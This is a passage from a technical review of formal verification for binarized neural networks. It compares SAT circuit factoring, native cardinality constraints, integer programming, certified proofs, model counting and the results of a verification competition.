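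Cheng and colleagues report neither the sizes of the formulas nor the savings from the factorings, so it is also unclear how much smaller the formulas were. If solving time were proportional to circuit size, sharing would have had to remove more than half of the circuit to explain the speedup. The greedy algorithm avoids at most 6% of the additions in an MNIST-sized layer with random weights when run on the whole layer at once, by the estimate in the previous section. Long stretches of identical weights in the trained networks, or splitting the layer into regions, could have raised this considerably. The new arrangement of the adders may instead have helped the solver in some other way.

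The reported times also cover only the solver, not the search for factorings or the conversion of the circuit into clauses. On the three MNIST questions that the solver answered both with and without sharing, sharing saved between 64 and 84 seconds each. If the search for factorings took longer than that, sharing would have saved no time on any one question. But one search serves every question about the same network. Checking every pair of the ten digits separately would take 45 questions, so sharing would save time overall even if the search took several minutes.

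### How demanding were the questions?

The thresholds in the table are counts of matches, which Cheng and colleagues also give as percentages of confidence. The percentages make the questions sound harder than they are. A count of c out of 100 corresponds to a score of 2c − 100 in ±1 form, so a count of 18 is a score of −64. Any count below half gives a negative score, meaning the last hidden layer provides more evidence against the class than for it. Nine of the ten satisfiable questions have thresholds below half, including all four for the largest network.

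An image that meets such a threshold in two classes may be very easy to find. As a rough model, suppose the outputs of the last hidden layer were coin flips. In the largest network, each score would average 500 with a standard deviation of about 16, so nearly every image would score more than 400 in both classes. In the MNIST network, about one image in 1,200 would score at least 60 in both. Trained networks don't behave like coin flips, and the real odds could be far better or worse. But Cheng and colleagues don't report trying random images, which would have taken seconds, so it isn't clear that a solver was needed to answer these questions.

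The two unsatisfiable questions may have been easy for the opposite reason. As explained earlier, if two output neurons have equal weights on *a* inputs and different weights on *d*, their scores can't both exceed *a* + *d*/2. For both to reach 90 out of 100, they would need at least 80 equal weights. For both to reach 475 out of 500, they would need at least 450. Two neurons with unrelated weights have about half in common, so their scores can't both exceed about 75%, and training them to tell two classes apart is unlikely to make their weights more similar. Cheng and colleagues don't list the weights, so this explanation is likely but not certain. If it is right, comparing the two neurons' weights would have given the proof almost instantly, while the solver took 31 minutes without sharing and 41 with it.

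Only an unsatisfiable result proves a network safe, and the experiment produced two such results. Sharing halved the verification time for one and increased it for the other. Neither was for the largest network, where the solver found counterexamples to weak properties.

Each question also concerns only one pair of classes. Cheng and colleagues don't report how accurately the three networks classify images, and a poorly trained network might be easier or harder to verify than a well-trained one.

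### Hard questions near the boundary

In one case, the solver could not determine, with or without sharing, whether any image can score 300 out of 500 in two classes on the smaller traffic sign network. Cheng and colleagues suspect that 300 is close to the threshold where the answer changes from satisfiable to unsatisfiable, and that such cases are extremely difficult for solvers.

A well-known parallel occurs in random formulas with three literals per clause, which change from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable at about 4.267 clauses per variable, according to *BeyondBench* (2025). Formulas with far fewer clauses usually have many solutions, so a solver soon finds one. Formulas with far more clauses tend to contain contradictions that a solver can reach sooner. *MILP-SAT-GNN* (2025) links the difficulty between these extremes to formulas that have few solutions or only one.

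A network's formula differs from a random one in that its ratio of clauses to variables barely changes when the threshold rises. Raising the threshold from 60 to 61 on the MNIST network affects at most about a dozen of roughly 700,000 gates, but it changes the number of images that meet the threshold. The parallel therefore supports the conjecture only to the extent that a formula's hardness depends on its number of solutions.

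The reported results fit the conjecture but are not a close test of it. On the smaller traffic sign network, the answer changes at a threshold between 200 and 475. If the two output neurons agree on about half their weights, it changes below about 375, and 300 is well inside that range. On the MNIST network, the answer changes above 60, probably by 75, and 60 was by far the slowest of the four thresholds tried.

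Evidence from a different kind of question is mixed. *In Search for a SAT-Friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture* (Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether small changes to an image could alter its label, for 100 images and several limits on the size of the change. Tight limits usually rule out such a change and loose ones almost always allow it, so the answers switch somewhere in the middle. An integer programming solver took longest at middle limits on two of three datasets, but a SAT solver showed no such peak on the same problems. However, the networks were sparse and trained to be easy for SAT solvers, and the SAT solver finished nearly all the problems within 100 seconds, which left little room for a peak to appear.

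Testing the conjecture properly requires many questions whose answers are already known. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) introduces a program that generates robustness questions with proven answers and adjustable difficulty. The program would need to be adapted to questions about two scores at once.

### What synthesis tools share unaided

Cheng and colleagues compared sharing with a circuit they had not optimized with any of ABC's commands. Those commands might have achieved some of the same improvement without any search for factorings.

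A study of chip design suggests that ordinary tools do find shared counts. In *Design Automation for Binarized Neural Networks*, Rusci, Cavigelli and Benini (2017) turned small convolutional BNNs into circuits for a commercial chip process. They made one version with changeable weights and one with the trained weights built in. For a network that reads 16 × 16 images, building in the weights reduced the area from 1.17 to 0.46 square millimeters.

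Part of that reduction comes from replacing XNOR gates with wires and inverters. But by Rusci and colleagues' estimates of gate areas, XNOR gates take up only about a fifth of a large neuron. They attribute the rest of the reduction to the synthesis tool reusing identical partial counts, which must recur often because a few binary weights have only a few combinations. They inferred this reuse from the areas and did not measure it.

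*NullaNet* (2018) also relies on standard synthesis to find logic shared by several neurons in a layer. ABC's structural hashing probably introduced some sharing into the direct translation too. Factoring can undo part of that sharing by changing which inputs each neuron adds together first, so the formula could shrink by less than the saving from the factorings suggests.

It is unclear whether full optimization would have been feasible for the largest traffic sign network. The tool that Rusci and colleagues used could handle a network with about 2.7 million connections, counting each position of a convolution separately. It failed on a network about four times as large, which needed more than 256 GB of memory. The traffic sign network, with 4.4 million connections, is between these two in size.

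### Later uses of the idea

Later researchers cite the method more often than they use it. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) mentions it as a way to exploit a BNN's structure but leaves it out of its comparison of solvers. Narodytska and colleagues (2020) observed that constraints in the same layer repeat partial sums. They judged the amount of sharing to be "rather small" in standard BNNs because nothing makes the weights follow a pattern, though they didn't measure it. Their judgment is reasonable for long stretches of identical weights, but as shown earlier, sharing short segments guarantees a large reduction in additions in any wide layer. They suggested training networks with regular patterns of zero weights to encourage sharing, and left this for future work.

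Sharing computations between neurons has had more direct use in circuit design. *Logic Synthesis of Binarized Neural Networks for Efficient Circuit Implementation* (Chi and Jiang, 2021) treats it as a problem of covering the weight matrix with blocks. Combined with pruning during training, their algorithm reduced the area and wiring of BNNs on FPGAs. Their goal was to build smaller circuits, which aren't always faster to verify.

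Henzinger and colleagues came closest to testing that last point. They adapted the idea to networks with several bits per weight, where the computationally demanding operation that gets repeated is multiplication. If one neuron uses 3x and another uses 6x, their program can compute 6x by shifting 3x one binary digit to the left. It goes through each neuron's outgoing weights in ascending order and checks for such shortcuts.

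Henzinger and colleagues then switched off each of their improvements in turn on a 6-bit MNIST network. With all of them on, the solver settled 318 robustness questions in 7.9 hours. Without the shared multiplications, it performed about the same, settling 316 in 7.7 hours. Without the simplified activation function, it settled only 88. They think that sharing links variables in ways that hinder their solver, Boolector, which tries a quick local search before translating the problem into SAT. Cheng and colleagues' solver received clauses from the start, so this explanation may not apply to it.

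## How do later ways of verifying these networks compare?

Later verifiers differ mainly in how they handle a neuron's count. Some still translate it into clauses, but others give the whole neuron to the solver as a single constraint or write it as a pair of linear inequalities. A small neuron makes the differences easy to follow:

x₁ + ¬x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2 ↔ x₄

This neuron has weights +1, −1 and +1 and a threshold of 2. Its output x₄ is true exactly when at least two of x₁, ¬x₂ and x₃ are true.

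### Counting in clauses

Narodytska and colleagues (2017) replaced adders with a sequential counter, which goes through the inputs one at a time. A variable r(i, j) is true if at least j of the first i inputs match their weights. It is true if r(i − 1, j) is true, or if r(i − 1, j − 1) is true and input i matches. The last variable, r(n, k), is the neuron's output. Each variable takes at most four clauses. With this encoding, unit propagation finds everything that a neuron's fixed output implies about its inputs, while with adders it can miss some of these implications.

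The drawback is size, because a neuron with n inputs and a threshold of k needs k(n − k + 1) of these variables. The small neuron needs four, but one with 784 inputs and a threshold of 392 needs 154,056 variables and about 600,000 clauses. Adders need about 11,000 clauses for the same neuron.

Removing inputs therefore greatly reduces the number of variables. A neuron with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50 needs 2,550 variables, a sixtieth as many for about an eighth of the inputs. In their 2020 follow-up, Narodytska and colleagues trained networks with many zero weights, which effectively remove inputs. Jia and Rinard also trained networks to suit their solver, spreading the zero weights evenly across layers and keeping the thresholds low. Results for such networks are weak evidence of how a method would do on a dense network that someone else has trained.

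### The neuron as a single constraint

Jia and Rinard's system, EEV, doesn't translate the count at all. Its solver, MiniSatCS, accepts a neuron as a reified cardinality constraint, meaning a condition that at least k of n literals are true, together with a variable that records whether the condition holds. The solver applies four rules, which Yang and colleagues set out in general form. On the small neuron they work as follows:

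| Known so far | Conclusion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| x₄ true, x₁ false | x₂ false, x₃ true | both remaining inputs must match |
| x₄ false, x₁ true | x₂ true, x₃ false | a second match would turn the neuron on |
| x₁ true, x₂ false | x₄ true | two inputs already match |
| x₁ false, x₂ true | x₄ false | at most one input can still match |

To apply the rules, a solver needs only two running totals per neuron, the number of inputs that match so far and the number still undecided. Each time it assigns a pixel in an MNIST network, it updates the totals of all 100 neurons in the first hidden layer.

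Every conclusion in the table corresponds to one clause in the direct list of combinations described at the start. The third row, for example, is the clause (¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₄). The solver writes down such a clause only when it needs one to explain a contradiction, so it gets the full benefit of the direct list without storing it.

Jia and Rinard used this to produce the first exact robustness results for nontrivial convolutional BNNs on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They report that verifying BNNs with EEV was hundreds to thousands of times faster than verifying real-valued networks of the same architectures with exact verifiers. The share of images verified was comparable in most cases. However, the speedup comes from binarization, the new solver and the solver-friendly training combined.

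Yang and colleagues built the same kind of constraint into CryptoMiniSat, a more modern solver, and their version learns shorter clauses. Suppose x₄ is false but x₁, ¬x₂ and x₃ are true, which is a contradiction. MiniSatCS learns a clause containing all three inputs, (x₄ ∨ ¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬x₃). The newer solver includes only as many inputs as the threshold requires, as in (x₄ ∨ ¬x₁ ∨ x₂), which rules out twice as many assignments. On 960 robustness questions from Baluta and colleagues, it was about twice as fast as MiniSatCS overall. Its slowest question took 75 seconds, compared with 309 for MiniSatCS.

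### The neuron as two inequalities

A neuron can also be written as two linear inequalities. Writing ¬x₂ as 1 − x₂, the small neuron becomes:

- x₁ + (1 − x₂) + x₃ ≥ 2x₄
- x₁ + (1 − x₂) + x₃ ≤ 1 + 2x₄

If x₄ is 1, the first line requires at least two matches and the second allows up to three. If x₄ is 0, the second line allows at most one. Integer programming software can use this form directly, as can pseudo-Boolean solvers, which extend SAT solvers to linear inequalities over true/false variables.

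An integer programming solver first allows variables to take fractional values, which makes the problem much easier, and then branches on those that must be whole numbers. This relaxation approximates neurons poorly. For a neuron with 784 inputs, a threshold of 392 and output y, the inequalities require the count to be at least 392y and at most 391 + 393y. At a count of 391 the neuron should be off, but the relaxed problem allows y to be as high as 391/392, or about 0.997. With such fractional outputs, the relaxed network can appear to misclassify an image when the real one cannot, so the solver has to branch many times to rule out the misclassification.

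Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022) used a simple formulation of this kind in *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks*. They compared BNNs with ordinary networks on MNIST, allowing each pixel to change by up to ε on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Allowed change ε | Mean time | Images verified | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binarized | 0.1 | 0.22 s | 88.2% | 95.6% |
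| Ordinary | 0.1 | 5.47 s | 94.3% | 98.2% |
| Binarized | 0.3 | 0.19 s | 61.8% | 95.6% |
| Ordinary | 0.3 | 7.12 s | 80.7% | 98.2% |

The BNN was 25 to 37 times faster to verify, but it was less robust. At ε = 0.3, the verifier could guarantee the label of fewer than two-thirds of the images. Lazarus and Kochenderfer acknowledge that the networks are not identical. The BNN also first converted each pixel to black or white, so a small change could flip only pixels close to the cutoff. This may have left the solver little to search.

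The second test used a controller that helps aircraft avoid collisions. Verification took 2.4 seconds for a BNN and 41 seconds for an ordinary network, but the BNN violated the safety property, which the ordinary network satisfied. A BNN with 8-bit inputs also satisfied the property, and verifying it took 5.7 seconds. The formulation as printed has a small flaw, because its inequalities allow either output when a neuron's sum is exactly 0. Proofs of safety remain valid, but a counterexample might be false and is worth checking by running the network on it.

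In *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, Kim and Luedtke (2025) reduced the need for branching by working through the network one layer at a time. They first look for neurons whose output can't change. If the pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, may change by a total of up to ε, the weighted sum of pixels in a first-layer neuron can't change by more than ε. If that sum is more than ε from the neuron's threshold, the neuron's output is fixed. Fixed neurons in one layer help to fix neurons in the next.

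They then look for pairs of neurons in the same layer that constrain each other. For example, two neurons might never be on together, or one might be on only when the other is. Each check is a small optimization problem over a single layer, without the troublesome inequalities above. When the program proves a relation, it adds it to the main problem.

The table compares the plain formulation with the full method on four of the nine MNIST networks, using ten images per network. The largest ε is averaged over the ten images, and the times are averaged over the questions both methods attempted.

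| Hidden layers | Largest ε proved in an hour, plain | With added relations | Time, plain | With added relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100 | 7.23 | 7.23 | 29 s | 7 s |
| 300, 200 | 5.45 | 6.28 | 780 s | 63 s |
| 300, 200, 100 | 4.30 | 5.45 | 612 s | 56 s |
| 500, 300, 200, 100 | 2.17 | 3.88 | 1,184 s | 68 s |

An ε of 7 would allow seven pixels to go from black to white, or 70 pixels to change by a tenth as much. On the larger networks, the pairwise relations mattered more than the fixed neurons. On the largest one, fixing neurons raised ε only from 2.17 to 2.34, and adding the pairwise relations raised it to 3.88. An older technique, which describes each neuron more tightly but separately, made the solver slower on average.

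The ε values measure what the software could prove in an hour, so their fall doesn't show that the larger networks are more fragile. The largest network was also the most accurate, with an error rate of 2.3% compared with 7.5% for the smallest.

### Proofs that another program can check

Yang and colleagues guard against solver bugs by requiring the solver to write out a proof whenever it reports that no counterexample exists. A much simpler program, cake_xlrup-BNN, checks that proof. The checker also has its own formal correctness proof, which extends down to its machine code.

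Their own example combines the small neuron with four other constraints: (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂), (¬x₁ ∨ x₃), ¬x₄, and the XOR constraint x₁ ⊕ ¬x₂ ⊕ ¬x₃ = 1. The proof that they contradict one another goes as follows:

1. Since x₄ is false, at most one of x₁, ¬x₂ and x₃ is true. This gives the clauses (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₃) and (x₂ ∨ ¬x₃).
2. If x₃ were true, x₁ would be false and x₂ true, which contradicts (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂). So x₃ is false.
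3. Then (¬x₁ ∨ x₃) makes x₁ false, and (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) makes x₂ false.
4. With all three false, the XOR constraint becomes 0 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 1 = 1. The left side is 0, so this is a contradiction.

Existing proof formats had no step for deriving a clause from a neuron, so solvers that handle neuron constraints natively, such as MiniSatCS, couldn't produce standard proofs. Yang and colleagues added this step to the format, the solver and the checker.

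They tested the result on the 125 unsatisfiable questions among the 960, with a limit of 500 seconds. The competing methods translated the same networks into clauses for the solver CaDiCaL or inequalities for the pseudo-Boolean solver RoundingSat.

| How the solver receives a neuron | Solver | Solved | Solved and proof checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clauses | CaDiCaL | 77 | 77 |
| Inequalities | RoundingSat | 123 | 67 |
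| Native constraint | CryptoMiniSat-BNN | 125 | 124 |

In solving time alone, the native solver was on average 26 times as fast as CaDiCaL and three times as fast as RoundingSat, over the questions that both solvers in each comparison finished. RoundingSat, which also avoids the clauses for counting, solved nearly as many questions as the native solver. This suggests that most of the improvement comes from avoiding those clauses, and less from the particular rules that replace them.

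The two differ much more once proof checking is included. RoundingSat solved 123 questions, but its checker, VeriPB, confirmed only 67 of the proofs in time. A faster checker could narrow the gap. Yang and colleagues used a 2023 version of VeriPB because the 2024 version was slightly slower on these problems. They also did not run VeriPB's formally verified version, so the 67 proofs were checked less rigorously than the proofs from the other two routes.

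Certification exposed a bug in Yang and colleagues' own solver. When a neuron's output is false, the solver rewrites "fewer than k of these are true" as "at least n − k + 1 of their opposites are true". For the small neuron, this gives:

¬x₁ + x₂ + ¬x₃ ≥ 2

The solver reversed the literals in the constraint but not in the separate lists it uses to detect when a variable changes, so it could count a match as a mismatch. If x₁ becomes false, for example, that is a match in the rewritten constraint, and only one more match is needed. A solver that recorded it as a mismatch would require both other inputs to match, and would wrongly rule out the case where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all false. If the only counterexample were of this kind, the solver would report that an unsafe network is safe.

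Yang and colleagues say the bug is hard to find by ordinary testing. They discovered it when they ran benchmark problems through the proof checker.

As with the hardware tools, the proof doesn't cover the translation of the network into constraints. The native format makes translation errors easier to spot, because each neuron is written on one line. The small neuron is written as "b 1 -2 3 0 2 4 0", which lists its inputs with their signs, then the threshold and the output variable.

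### How many inputs fail?

Of the 960 robustness questions, 835 have a counterexample, so a count of the failures is often more informative than a yes or no.

A decision diagram can count exactly how many input combinations turn a neuron on. It is a flowchart that branches on one input at a time, and for a single neuron it only has to track the number of matches so far. The small neuron needs four boxes: one for x₁, two for x₂ (with no match or one match so far) and one for x₃. Working backward from the end shows that four of the eight combinations turn the neuron on.

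A decision diagram for a whole network is much harder to build, because it may have to track many neurons' counts at once. Shih and colleagues (2019) and Zhang and colleagues (2021) developed decision-diagram methods for BNNs. Kim and Luedtke cite both as methods for counting the misclassified images near a given image.

Approximate counters avoid building such a diagram. ApproxMC, which Yang and colleagues extended, adds random XOR constraints to the formula. Each constraint requires a randomly chosen set of variables to contain an odd (or even) number of 1s, which removes about half the solutions. The program adds constraints until few enough solutions remain to list. If 48 remain after 20 constraints, the estimate is 48 × 2²⁰, or about 50 million. That would be about one in 49,000 of the roughly 2.45 trillion ways to flip up to five pixels of an MNIST image.

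With the settings that Yang and colleagues used, the estimate has at least an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true count. If the true count were 50 million, the estimate would usually be between 28 and 90 million. The estimate is too rough to compare two similar networks, but it easily distinguishes a failure rate of one in a thousand from one in a billion.

Each counter had 5,000 seconds per question:

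| Counter | How it receives a neuron | Counted, of 960 | Count also certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganak (exact) | clauses | 424 | no certificates |
| ApproxMC | clauses | 770 | no certificates |
| ApproxMC-PB | inequalities | 816 | no certificates |
| ApproxMC-BNN | native constraint | 868 | no certificates |
| ApproxMCCert | clauses | 663 | 41 |
| ApproxMCCert-BNN | native constraint | 832 | 827 |

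Without certificates, the native counter completed 98 more questions than the best clause-based one. With certificates, the native counter completed 86% of the questions, while the clause-based counter completed 4%. On the questions that both certified, the native counter was 218 times as fast.

The gap is so wide because a counting certificate has to list the solutions the program found, with a value for every variable. In a clause translation, most of the variables are intermediate results of the counting, such as carry bits, so each solution becomes very long. The native form has variables only for the inputs and the neurons.

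The checker confirms that the program found all the solutions that remained after it added its random XOR constraints. It cannot confirm that those constraints led to an accurate estimate of the total, so a certified count still has only the 80% guarantee.

### Does factoring still matter?

Solvers such as CryptoMiniSat-BNN use native constraints, which have no adders, so there is no circuit for factoring to shrink and the saving that Cheng and colleagues define does not apply. Shared counts could still help by giving the solver a variable that describes what several neurons have in common.

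This example isn't from any of the papers. Two neurons with the same weights on the same 20 inputs and the same threshold of 11 always give the same output. In a circuit with a shared count, this is obvious because the same gates compute both outputs. A solver with two separate native constraints has to prove it by deriving clauses from one neuron at a time.

Suppose the first neuron is on and the second is off, so that at least 11 inputs match and at most 10 do. For every set of 10 inputs, some assignment makes exactly those 10 fail to match. This assignment violates only the first neuron's constraint, and only a clause that contains all 10 inputs can rule it out. There are 184,756 such sets, so the proof needs at least that many clauses. By the same argument, the second neuron needs another 167,960, one for each set of 11 inputs that match. A pseudo-Boolean solver can add the two inequalities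 to get the contradiction 0 ≥ 1.

A program could easily delete exact duplicates beforehand. But if the thresholds were 11 and 12, the neurons would no longer be duplicates, and proving that the second can't be on while the first is off would still take at least 30,000 clauses. Relations this strict should be rare, because real neurons tend to agree on only about half their weights. Still, the example shows that native constraints can make some reasoning across neurons much harder.

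Kim and Luedtke's relations between pairs of neurons address this weakness most directly. They let the solver infer something about one neuron's output from another's, though they don't share any counting. They sped up the search considerably on Kim and Luedtke's larger networks, which is some evidence that information about several neurons at once is useful even without a circuit.

None of the work described here combines factoring with native constraints, though Yang and colleagues' input format would already allow it. For a shared set of 300 inputs, one could define 300 new variables, where the j-th is true if at least j of the inputs match. Each definition is an ordinary neuron constraint. Every neuron in the group would then count these 300 variables instead of the original inputs.

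This would make the formula larger, because the definitions contain 90,000 literals and the neurons get no shorter. It could help only if the solver used the new variables to find much shorter proofs. Defining these variables only for values of j near the neurons' thresholds would add fewer literals, but the shared variables would no longer give the exact count.

The type of question probably matters too. If only five pixels may flip, each first-layer count can change by at most five, so most of the counting is done before the search begins. Cheng and colleagues asked about all possible images, so none of the counts are restricted in advance. Yang and colleagues tested native constraints only on robustness, so their experiments don't show that factoring is obsolete for questions like those Cheng and colleagues asked.

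### General-purpose verifiers

Most neural network verifiers are designed for ordinary networks, and the leading ones work by bound propagation. They compute a range for each neuron's value, layer by layer, and split the problem into cases when the ranges are too wide to be conclusive. This method has trouble with the sign function. If a neuron's sum could be anywhere between −1 and 500, its output could be −1 or +1, so the range doesn't narrow down the output even though the sum is almost certainly positive. With the more common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with 0, the same range would only become 0 to 500.

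The annual verification contest has included a BNN benchmark since 2023. The benchmark consists of 45 robustness questions, with up to eight minutes for each, about three convolutional networks that recognize German traffic signs. Each network has between 0.9 and 1.8 million parameters. The only one with purely binary parameters is also the least accurate, at 81.5% compared with 95.3% and 96.5% for the others.

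In the first year, only four of the seven tools produced results on the benchmark, according to *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (2023). In 2025 it was still in the contest's extended track, which is for benchmarks that fewer than half the participants vote to include (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). It was in the regular track in the 2026 statistics from Ladner and colleagues, which suggests growing support, although six of the 13 tools left it off their lists of benchmarks.

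α,β-CROWN, a bound propagation tool that runs on graphics processors, won in both years. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the regular track and scored 2,344 points. The track has 24 benchmarks worth at most 100 points each, so it lost only 56 points and must have scored at least 44 on the traffic sign benchmark. But the best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points however few questions it solves, so a good score doesn't mean that a tool solved most of the 45 traffic sign questions, some of which remained unsolved.

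Vibecheck came second with 2,279 points. Its developers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code. The contest listed no incorrect results for Vibecheck, but it listed 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN, all established tools. Agate, a new tool, had 955, which its developer attributes partly to a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples.

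The list includes missing counterexamples as well as wrong answers, so these numbers overstate how often a tool called an unsafe network safe. But they still support the case for proofs. Ladner and colleagues write that a longer-term goal for the contest is to require tools to prove their "safe" verdicts. Yang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no fully verified proof checker existed for verifiers of ordinary networks.

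### Why the times can't be compared

It is tempting to rank these methods by their published times. Cheng and colleagues' solver needed minutes for an MNIST network, Kim and Luedtke's about a minute, and Lazarus and Kochenderfer's a fifth of a second. But they were answering very different questions:

| Tests by | What may change in the image | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | every pixel, with no reference image | 90 minutes |
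| Lazarus and Kochenderfer | each pixel by up to 0.1 or 0.3, before conversion to black or white | 2 minutes |
| Kim and Luedtke | shades of gray, up to a total change of ε | 1 hour |
| Yang and colleagues | a limited number of black or white pixels | 500 seconds |
| The 2026 contest, traffic signs | each color value by up to 1 to 15 steps | 8 minutes |

The networks differ in size, density and training, and the computers range from a desktop to a supercomputing cluster. The averages also cover questions of different difficulty. Kim and Luedtke deliberately produced hard questions by searching for the largest value of ε that each method could prove. Lazarus and Kochenderfer used fixed values, and most of their questions were easy.

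The fairest comparisons test different methods on the same questions, networks and machine. In such a comparison, native constraints clearly beat clause translations on the 960 questions from Baluta and colleagues. However, the clauses in that test did not come from a factored circuit, so the result doesn't show how native constraints compare with the method of Cheng and colleagues.
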